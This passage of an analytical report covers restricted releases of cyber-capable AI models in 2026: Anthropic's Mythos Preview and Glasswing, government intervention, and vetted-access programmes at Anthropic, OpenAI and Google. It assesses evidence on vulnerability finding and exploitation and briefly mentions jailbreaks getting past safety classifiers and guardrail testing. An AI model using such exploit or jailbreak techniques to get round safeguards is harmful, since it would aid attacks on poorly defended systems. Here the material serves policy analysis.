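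Anthropic said it supported giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order followed no transparent process. It had received no written details of the government's concern. It also argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases, since every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses. This position is compatible with what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview in April, when it did not yet have safeguards it considered strong enough for a public release.

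On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, as Semafor first reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026) noted that it was unclear which companies would receive it. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with officials over access to Mythos 5 for the remaining Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

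To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained another classifier, which it said blocked the Amazon method in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocked and redirected more of programmers' harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. By Anthropic's account, government testers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that strong, the shutdown may have added little security.

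Anthropic also promised that if a future model significantly advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it would let the government test the model and its safeguards before a broad release. It would also report serious jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale. Bove also cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic's later cooperation may therefore reflect commercial caution as much as agreement about the danger.

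### Access by application

In August, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), Anthropic further widened access to the model's hacking skills by making them available to more defenders through security companies' products, and it set aside $35 million in credits for open-source developers.

On 6 October Anthropic replaced the hand-picked list of partners with a system that security professionals could apply to join. Its Cyber Verification Program had previously offered a single level of access to Opus and Sonnet models, with looser safeguards for approved users. The new version added Mythos 5.1 and had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes as follows:

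| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | Authorised break-in tests, developing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
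| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that want Red Team Access must show that they do this kind of work, for example with testers' professional certificates, and must carry out background checks. Some uses remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data. Anthropic also stores most participants' data to look for misuse.

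Six months after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, an independent researcher with a paid personal plan could apply to use its successor. Access now depends mostly on whether applicants can prove who they are and what they do. This lets in far more defenders, but attackers could forge credentials or take over an approved account. To address account takeovers, Anthropic made its API keys expire within seven days. It plans to stop accepting these keys for Defense Access from 15 December and already does not accept them for the higher tiers.

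Existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access and did not need new approval for current models. Anthropic reviews every other application for this tier together with the US government. An October version of the programme's page lists reasons the company might turn an applicant down. Anthropic considers whether someone could force the applicant to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

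Anthropic kept this arrangement for its November models. It offered Fable 5.2 to the public and included Mythos 5.2 in all three tiers. A foreign electricity company that wants the fewest restrictions when testing its own grid therefore has to satisfy American officials as well as Anthropic.

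## Were the claims about Mythos Preview sound?

Anthropic defended its restriction of Mythos Preview with three claims: the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, this skill would be dangerous if the public had access to it, and a limited release was the right response. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model can be far better than its predecessors and still give attackers little they don't already have, and a real danger may call for a remedy other than limited release.

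In April 2026 almost all the public evidence came from Anthropic. By November outsiders had tested the model, tried to repeat its best-known findings with cheaper models, and checked the company's list of reported flaws.

### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

The most useful early evidence came from AISI, a government body with no model to sell. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

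These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real break-in can take dozens of steps across several machines. AISI had therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps and, by AISI's estimate, would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might get further.

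The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. Nobody was defending it, it lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The attack also started inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once it had a way in, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching that equipment.

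AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in mid-May, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten, so about five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, a rival had matched the score that made Mythos Preview notable in April. The newer Mythos Preview looks better than GPT-5.5, but with only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

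AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both came in well above that trend. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed a cap on tokens, so the tests had become too easy to show which model was better.

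### How far ahead was it?

An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the weakness to do something forbidden, such as taking control of the machine. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap in both skills. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found much stronger support for a leap in writing exploits than in finding weaknesses.

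Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Sceptics had pointed out that the two models scored similarly on many tests. Epoch AI explained that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that several benchmarks were too easy to reveal a difference between the two models.

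The gap was much wider on ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a specialist in penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission), reports that Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 16 to 18 of the flaws and GPT-5.5 on one or two. Anthropic had supported the benchmark's development. The full test records were public for the other models but not for the April version of Mythos Preview, so the result is harder to check than AISI's, though both put Mythos Preview ahead.

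It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was than older models at finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations recorded publicly, and the total was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits for this work, and older models might also have found many more flaws with that much funding.

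The best evidence of a real improvement comes from Firefox. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version while testing Mythos Preview. Some of this twelvefold increase may have come from a longer or more expensive search.

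The strongest evidence against the claims comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, expected a long list of flaws from Mythos Preview but got five supposed vulnerabilities, only one of which was real, and it was not serious. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found more advanced flaws than earlier tools had, and called the publicity around it "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". The penetration tester replies that curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world and does far less than a browser, so it gives attackers fewer openings. Other AI tools had also already found a dozen or more flaws in it. Stenberg's experience is good evidence that those tools had left little to find in curl, but most software has been examined far less.

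### Small models and the showcase findings

Many sceptics relied on an experiment by AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had publicised and gave only the relevant code to small, cheap models. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let an outsider take complete control of a machine running its file-sharing service. All eight models found it, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which cost $0.11 per million tokens, compared with at least $25 for Mythos Preview.

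The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was harder to find. Computers number the data they send over a connection, and the numbers start again from zero after about four billion. OpenBSD compared these numbers incorrectly when they were very far apart, so an attacker could choose one that passed two contradictory checks and crashed the machine. The larger gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole sequence and Kimi K2 part of it, but Qwen3 32B rated the code "robust to such scenarios". The prompt included an instruction to consider what happens when the numbers start again, which revealed much of the answer.

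Confirming a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding one in a whole program. By Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview started with a whole program and little more than an instruction to find a vulnerability. It had to select which of the program's many functions to examine, and to reject code that looked suspicious but was sound.

Fort's own follow-up shows how hard it is for models to reject false alarms. After a reader noticed that a small model still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort gave six models both versions, three times each. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. If a model with that error rate checked 10,000 functions, one of which was faulty, it would raise about 6,700 alarms, and only one would be real. Repaired code looks more like faulty code than most code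 does, so the error rate across all 10,000 functions would probably be lower. But even an error rate of 1% would produce about 100 false alarms for that one flaw.

The security company Semgrep ran a somewhat more realistic test, described in *Needles and haystacks*. It gave five models, including Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two open-weight models, the whole file containing the OpenBSD flaw and a simple request to find it, with eight attempts each. None gave a completely correct account of the flaw. Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, picking out the right function in all eight attempts but treating it as the main problem in only one. In another replication, by Vidoc, Opus 4.6 reproduced the flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. The results evidently depend a good deal on how the testers set up the search.

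Fort acknowledged that AISLE had not tested whether small models could search a whole codebase, but argued that a cheap model is good enough once a well-designed system has narrowed the search. AISLE's record gives this some support. Since mid-2025 its system had used various companies' models to find more than 180 flaws that outsiders confirmed, including all 12 in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw using cheap models and a system to narrow the search, but did not claim to have done the same with the OpenBSD flaw.

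AISLE did not show that small models could match Mythos Preview at writing exploits. The FreeBSD flaw gave an attacker room for about 304 bytes of data, but the full attack needed more than 1,000, so Mythos Preview split it across 15 requests. When Fort described the problem to the small models, none proposed this. Several suggested shorter attacks that looked plausible, but Fort did not test them. He agreed that Mythos Preview stands apart in this kind of invention, but replied that defenders need it less often than they need reliable ways to find, sort and fix flaws.

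### What became of the "thousands" of flaws

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made the most precise early objection. The AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* quotes her as saying that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rates. A tool that reports thousands of flaws is useful only if most of them are real, since someone has to check each one. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, from flyingpenguin, added that the 244-page system card contained no count of zero-day vulnerabilities, although the launch announcement had advertised thousands.

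Anthropic gave a partial answer on 22 May. It had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 to be high or critical, so nearly a third of the real flaws were less serious than the model had rated them.

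One of the confirmed flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, and so run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The maintainers have since fixed it.

Anthropic also began publishing running totals of reports and patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

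| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November the outside firms had checked 6,376 findings of all severities and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic had found thousands of real flaws, though the November figures also include findings from other Claude models. But somebody may already have reported a confirmed finding, or the maintainers may not consider it worth fixing. Anthropic also pays the firms, sends them the most serious-looking findings first, and had passed 3,225 reports to maintainers without this check. The confirmation rate may not hold for the roughly 28,000 findings that nobody had reviewed or reported.

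Khlaaf's other point still stands, because Anthropic's totals do not show how many of the same flaws an existing tool would have found, or how many false alarms that tool would have raised. The closest thing to a comparison comes from Cloudflare, a network company that used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Its staff considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Outsiders can't check this either, because the code is private, and they can't check most of the more than 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing partners had reported by May.

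In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, compared Anthropic's totals with its public ledger of individual findings after nearly five months and found that they did not match. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while the ledger listed 202. Anthropic had also withdrawn 245 entries, more than the ledger showed as fixed, and Garrity took this as a reason to doubt the claimed accuracy. That comparison is weak evidence of inaccuracy, because patches take months and the withdrawals made up only 9% of the ledger, about the error rate Anthropic had reported.

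Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Of the flaws that both Claude and a project's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers know best how people use their software and which code an attacker can reach. Anthropic's early claims of thousands of serious flaws relied partly on the model's own ratings, so they probably overstated the number.

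In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. He also found it strange that so few of the flaws in the May figures had patches. Anthropic had followed the industry's usual practice of keeping a flaw secret for up to 90 days so that maintainers can fix it. It said that many maintainers are volunteers who were already struggling with floods of poor AI-written bug reports, and that some had asked it to slow down. Companies fixing their own code went faster, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a security tool that ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy.

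This is a good explanation for the slow start, but by November maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the reported flaws. Anthropic had told maintainers about only 1,862 of the 6,009 findings that the outside firms had confirmed, partly because it lacked the capacity to report them all. Garrity found that maintainers had already patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them.

### Would public access have been dangerous?

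The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Mythos Preview was a modest improvement on existing abilities. He was answering a New York Times column by Thomas Friedman, who feared that every criminal and terrorist group would soon be able to hack major infrastructure. Newport pointed out that in 2024 researchers had got GPT-4 to exploit 87% of a set of known flaws, and that Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 zero-day vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on one benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, a gain Newport called "solid incremental progress".

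Newport was right that the ability wasn't new, and it was reasonable to discount a company's claims until others had checked them. But the benchmark is weaker evidence than it looks, because it tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, and top models were already near its ceiling. Even on this test, Mythos Preview failed half as often as Opus 4.6. Newport also cited AISLE's experiment twice, once under Fort's name and once as the work of Hugging Face, whose chief executive had only quoted it. A reader pointed out the mistake in a comment.

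Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, responded with *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He wrote that the demonstration had sandboxing switched off, that open-weight models could do a fair amount of the same work, and that the model was only incrementally better. (A sandbox confines a web page's code so that it can't reach the rest of the computer.) He felt that "we were played".

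The sandbox objection applies to Anthropic's best-known Firefox test, but the company also reported an attack that combined four browser flaws to escape the sandbox. ExploitBench left the usual protections in place, although a model could get full marks without escaping the sandbox. Marcus's point about incremental progress fits the evidence on finding flaws better than the evidence on exploiting them.

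Marcus changed position somewhat after AISI published its tests. In *Claude Mythos, evaluated*, Marcus still thought the press had oversold the model, but accepted that it "really does arm attackers to a greater degree" than earlier models. Marcus took some comfort from AISI's finding that the model could attack only small and weakly defended networks with any certainty. A reader replied that this describes most private individuals' computers.

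Several groups of security specialists found the danger credible. Mozilla's staff considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, though the model had found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that models such as Mythos Preview and OpenAI's had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare both found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Maintainers tend to put off fixing minor flaws, which is more dangerous when a model can combine them.

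These companies had early access through Anthropic, and some of them sell security products, so they had reasons to be generous. Others had less at stake. The penetration tester's essay concluded that Mythos Preview was probably much better than other models at finding and exploiting unknown flaws, though not at hacking in general. According to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, the US National Security Agency used the model to probe the agency's own classified networks in a controlled exercise, which people online mistook for a real breach. The exercise suggests that the agency took the model seriously as an attacker.

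Epoch AI thought that if such a model were widely available, maintainers would probably have to patch flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. Glasswing's slow progress is the best evidence for this. An attacker with Mythos Preview could have looked for flaws in the same open-source projects, and most of the flaws Anthropic reported in them were still unpatched months later. Schneier's complaint that almost nothing had a patch is therefore also a reason not to release the model to everyone.

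It is hard to say how much damage a public release would have caused. Criminals often have easier ways into a system, such as a stolen password, than an unknown flaw. As sceptics pointed out, GPT-5.5 was on public sale by the time Epoch AI wrote its review and had caused no catastrophe. But it was much weaker than Mythos Preview at writing exploits, the skill with the clearest evidence of a leap. The evidence supports a serious risk to poorly defended systems, but not Friedman's fear that any small group could take down major infrastructure.

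### Was restriction the right response?

Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing" on *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, an episode of the Core Memory podcast released on 21 April 2026. Altman runs Anthropic's closest rival and had an obvious interest in playing down a model that OpenAI could not yet match. OpenAI itself gave the best reply to his charge in August, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its own unreleased model, Astra. Altman's remark addresses only the publicity, and a model that is good for publicity can also be frightening.

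Readers of Marcus's posts recalled GPT-2, which OpenAI had also held back over concerns about misuse. The evidence for Mythos Preview was much better. OpenAI had no measurements of harm when it announced GPT-2, while Anthropic could point to working exploits and to flaws that maintainers had already fixed.

Another explanation is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the model widely and presented a shortage as caution. The leaked draft, the worries at the White House and the limits on Fable 5 subscriptions give this some support, although Anthropic denied in the spring that it was short of computing power.

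A shortage of computing power could explain why few people got Mythos Preview in April, but it doesn't explain the form of the restriction. A company short of computing power can raise prices, limit how much each customer uses or open a waiting list. Anthropic instead chose users by the software they maintained and let them use the model only for security work. Cost may well have contributed to the wait for a general release, but it can't account for the continued limits on hacking. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so serving a hacking request should cost about as much with either, yet Anthropic still kept Mythos 5 from the public.

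Khlaaf's stronger objection was that Anthropic could present the lack of a public release as a public service, when it also kept independent experts from checking the company's claims. Henry Ajder, a specialist in generative AI quoted in the same article, disagreed that this was "security theatre" and found the claims substantial. Anthropic did let AISI, XBOW and others test the model, and not all of their results were flattering. XBOW, which tests software for security flaws, found it a major advance but thought the cheaper GPT-5.5 was probably better for most purposes. But Anthropic decided who could test the model, and access could end for reasons unrelated to the research. Straight Arrow News reports that the US government's June order cut off AISI along with other foreign users.

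Fort worried that so much attention to one restricted model might discourage organisations from using tools they could already buy. Anthropic wrote in May that public models could find many flaws, and it released tools to help customers use those models. For many defenders, starting with an older model probably mattered more than getting into Glasswing.

The head start had visible results for those inside the programme. Mozilla made 271 fixes, Palo Alto Networks issued more than five times its usual number of patches in one release, and Oracle said it was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These are large companies that control their own code. Volunteer maintainers got many reports but much less help fixing them, although Anthropic had set aside money for open-source work.

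In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus called it "admirable" that Anthropic had not released a potentially dangerous technology, but feared that some competitors would not do the same. Marcus disliked leaving the decision to a company and wanted government oversight of releases, partly because outsiders cannot tell a real warning from an advertisement. The order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June showed that oversight can be abrupt and poorly explained.

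### What the June release showed

Axios pointed out how quickly Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards good enough to releasing a model to the public. The change looks even quicker in Anthropic's own statements. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse, and 18 days later, on 9 June, it described its new ones as "robust enough for a general release". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that the launch came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to sell its shares.

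Still, Anthropic did not release the ability it had warned about, as Bloomberg Government noted in its headline, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If Anthropic had decided that the danger was imaginary, it could have avoided complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers caught. In September, Anthropic was still limiting the less restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

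The June release is therefore better evidence that Anthropic had built safeguards than that it had exaggerated in April. Classifiers take time to train and test, so most of the work was probably well under way when Anthropic wrote its statement in May. But without a published standard for the safeguards, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had lowered its requirements to launch on time.

The release could not show what attackers would have done with an unrestricted Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a closer test, because anyone can download it and it matched the newer Mythos 5 in some of AISI's tests. In July AISI had cautioned that its estimate of open models' lag did not predict whether they would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi did so about seven months after Anthropic's announcement. A rise in attacks using Kimi would support Anthropic's warning. The absence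 of a rise would be weaker evidence against the warning, because some defenders had used those seven months to fix their software.

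## Early access for vetted users at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI began checking the identity of security specialists in February 2026, two months before Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, and Google announced its own restricted security model in July. By November, releasing powerful models to approved defenders first had become common. Google did this twice in six weeks, with Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, and released each model to the public 13 days later.

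### Vetted security users at OpenAI

OpenAI's programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak. At first, members only had to pass an automated identity check. OpenAI later added higher tiers for people who could show that they worked as defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Companies could also request access for a whole team.

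In April, a week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for these vetted users. OpenAI fine-tuned it from GPT-5.4, which was already on general sale, to refuse fewer requests for legitimate security work. It can also help reverse-engineer compiled software, as Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* describes. Companies usually sell programs without the source code, so an analyst who suspects that a program contains malware has to work out what it does from the machine instructions. An attacker looking for vulnerabilities in a commercial product does the same work. OpenAI often can't tell the two apart from the request alone, so it has to consider who is making it.

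Individual members show a government ID and go through checks like those banks run on new customers. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that from 1 September they also had to log in with a passkey tied to a physical device, or go back to the standard models. OpenAI's help page gave existing members until 1 October. The passkey requirement makes it harder for a thief to take over an approved account, which an initial ID check cannot prevent. Organisations apply separately and describe their security capabilities and the defensive work they plan to do. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reported that OpenAI may also limit what approved customers can do when it cannot see their use, for example because it stores none of their data.

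OpenAI says all this fits its preference for releasing models widely and learning from how people use them. *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders* summarises the argument that objective identity checks let the company admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams without deciding arbitrarily who deserves access. A week after OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing over Mythos Preview.

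The two companies' approaches were closer than that remark implied. OpenAI did withhold less, because the public could still use GPT-5.4 with its ordinary refusals, whereas Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public entirely. But an ID check reveals little about what applicants will do, so OpenAI also considers the risk, the intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", and it does not approve everyone. That last criterion requires the kind of judgement that objective checks were supposed to avoid. Anthropic has moved towards OpenAI's approach, since individuals can now apply to its Cyber Verification Program.

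OpenAI also vets users in biology. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research, which it offers to approved organisations. The case for vetting is different from the one in software security. A software maker can sometimes fix a flaw within days, and the flaw is of little use to attackers once users install the fix. Nobody can protect people against a new pathogen that quickly, so a head start of a few weeks for approved laboratories would achieve very little. Vetting in biology makes more sense as a long-term restriction, which lets researchers get help that would be dangerous in other hands. The restriction has to last as long as the danger does, and it works only if generally available models keep refusing the same requests.

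### Google's Fairwind Program

In spring 2026 Google did not plan to build a separate security model. Francis DeSouza, the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, told a company conference that Gemini had become good at security along with everything else. "You shouldn't expect to see a cyber version that's different," he said, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI*.

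On 21 July Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, available only to governments and trusted partners. It attributed the restriction to the technology's "dual-use nature", but also promoted the model as a cheaper alternative to "large, costly cybersecurity models". Anthropic and OpenAI already had security models with restricted access, so Google was probably responding to its competitors as well as to the danger.

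Six weeks later, on 2 September, Google turned this pilot into the Fairwind Program, with more than 650 partners and a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. The model works inside CodeMender, a system that finds flaws, writes fixes and checks them. Four Flynn, a Google vice president for security, justified early access much as Anthropic had justified Glasswing, calling the head start an "adaptation window" (Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Google gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power companies, and large technology platforms.

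Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the rules for partners, which differ from OpenAI's mainly in leaving out individuals:

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Google's Fairwind Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Adults and organisations | Organisations |
| Main checks | Government ID for individuals; capabilities and planned work for organisations | Security history and record of ethical conduct |
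| Login | Hardware-backed passkey for individuals | Multi-factor login that resists phishing |
| Permitted work | Defensive security | Defence and academic research, including authorised attack simulations and malware analysis |

Fairwind began with about 13 times as many organisations as Glasswing, and attackers could try to get in through any of them. As with LLaMA's weights, the risk grows with every recipient. If each of 650 partners had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 48%. Google's rules address the kind of failure that exposed Mythos Preview on its first day, when outsiders got in with a contractor's help. Partners may give access only to their internal security teams, must track who uses it, and may not share or resell it.

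Google's data-retention requirements are less strict than Anthropic's. KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) reports that Fairwind partners can use the model without Google retaining any of their data. A hospital with patient records has good reason to want this, but it leaves Google with less evidence if someone misuses the model and makes Google more dependent on the partner's own logs.

The programme also helps Google sell cloud services. Applicants have to contact their Google Cloud account team, and Google directs those who are not yet customers to a page on how to become one. An organisation may therefore have to become a customer before Google vets it. The arrangement also has a safety reason, because Google can supervise use more easily on its own cloud than elsewhere.

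### Thirteen days with Argon, thirteen with Carbon

In the autumn, Google applied the procedure it had used for Flash Cyber, a specialised model, to its general-purpose flagship models. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, announced Argon on 30 September (Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*). Fairwind partners and Google's own teams would get a version without guardrails against hacking, and everyone else would later get one with them.

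Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that Google was waiting mostly to finish the safeguards. Google was still adjusting the guardrails in response to early testers. It was also strengthening protections against misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of models before release. On 13 October Kavukcuoglu opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

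Google staged Carbon's release in the same way. It gave the model to selected defenders on 28 October and promised it to others "as soon as possible", again citing the government's tests and further work on the safeguards. On 10 November it opened Carbon to the same groups as Argon (Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

Google also did safety work during this period. The Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report (2026) covers testing by outsiders and measures how many kinds of dangerous request the safeguards catch and how well they resist jailbreaks. However, developers can do much of this work before a preview begins. The preview adds real users, who may find that the guardrails block ordinary work or miss something Google's testers did not think to try. Outsiders would need to compare the guardrails on the first day with those on the thirteenth to know how much these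 users contributed.

Google's two previews lasted equally long, each beginning on a Wednesday and ending on a Tuesday. That would be a coincidence if Google had waited for each model's safeguards to reach a certain standard. A timetable seems more likely, perhaps one that depended on the government's tests. There are only two cases, and a company can set a date in advance and still be willing to postpone it. But the matching lengths make it harder to argue that the results of each preview decided when it ended.

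### How much patching fits into two weeks

Google's argument about an adaptation window depends on defenders being able to find a flaw, confirm it, write and test a fix, and install it on the affected machines before the window closes. AI speeds up the early steps most. Flynn wrote that CodeMender could produce verified patches in minutes, compared with weeks by hand.

Google's own practice suggests how long the whole process takes. Project Zero, its team of vulnerability researchers, gives software makers the usual 90 days to fix a flaw. If they do, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. The two periods total 120 days, about nine times as long as the Argon preview.

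Installing a patch can by itself take longer than 13 days. A 2021 US directive gave federal agencies two weeks, by default, to deal with newly listed flaws that attackers were already exploiting. In its 2025 report on data breaches, the telecoms company Verizon looked at serious flaws in firewalls and other devices on the edge of company networks. Organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of them over the year, and took a median of 32 days to do it. If a constant share of the remaining fixes is made each day, about a quarter of the eventual fixes would be in place after 13 days, covering roughly 13% of all the flaws. The figure would be lower if the patch was not ready on the first day of the preview.

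These figures predate tools such as CodeMender, and some organisations are much faster. A company that runs its own code on its own servers can find a flaw and remove it for every customer within a week, and Anthropic's customers were similarly quick with their own code. A hospital that buys its software has to wait for the supplier to write a fix, then test it and install it without disrupting care. In one of Google's showcase findings, Argon discovered a critical flaw that exposed sensitive personal information in software used by hospitals around the world. Zorz noted that Google did not name the software or disclose whether its maker had fixed the flaw.

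Some defenders had Argon for much longer than the official preview. The security company Wiz used it to find flaws in the web programming language PHP on 19 August, according to KIberblick. That was 42 days before Google announced the model and 55 days before the general release. Eight weeks is enough time to fix many flaws, but Google owns the company that got this longer head start.

Defenders can also keep their head start after the public gets the model, because approved defenders have a version without the guardrails, while an attacker who signs up as an ordinary customer has to get past them. If the guardrails hold, this advantage lasts for months, and a preview of 13 days is nearly as good as one of 30. If they fail, a 13-day preview will have protected only the organisations that patched fastest. The preview is therefore easier to justify as a last test of the guardrails than as time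 for everyone to patch their software.

A much longer preview would be hard to fit into Google's release schedule. Argon was Google's newest generally available flagship for only four weeks before Carbon replaced it, and Google released another model, Gemini 4 Neon, eight days after opening Carbon. A 90-day preview of Argon would have lasted until 29 December, after Carbon had already replaced it. Even the 13-day preview had a commercial cost, since it took up a large part of the time in which Google could sell Argon as its best model.

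### What Google gained from the previews

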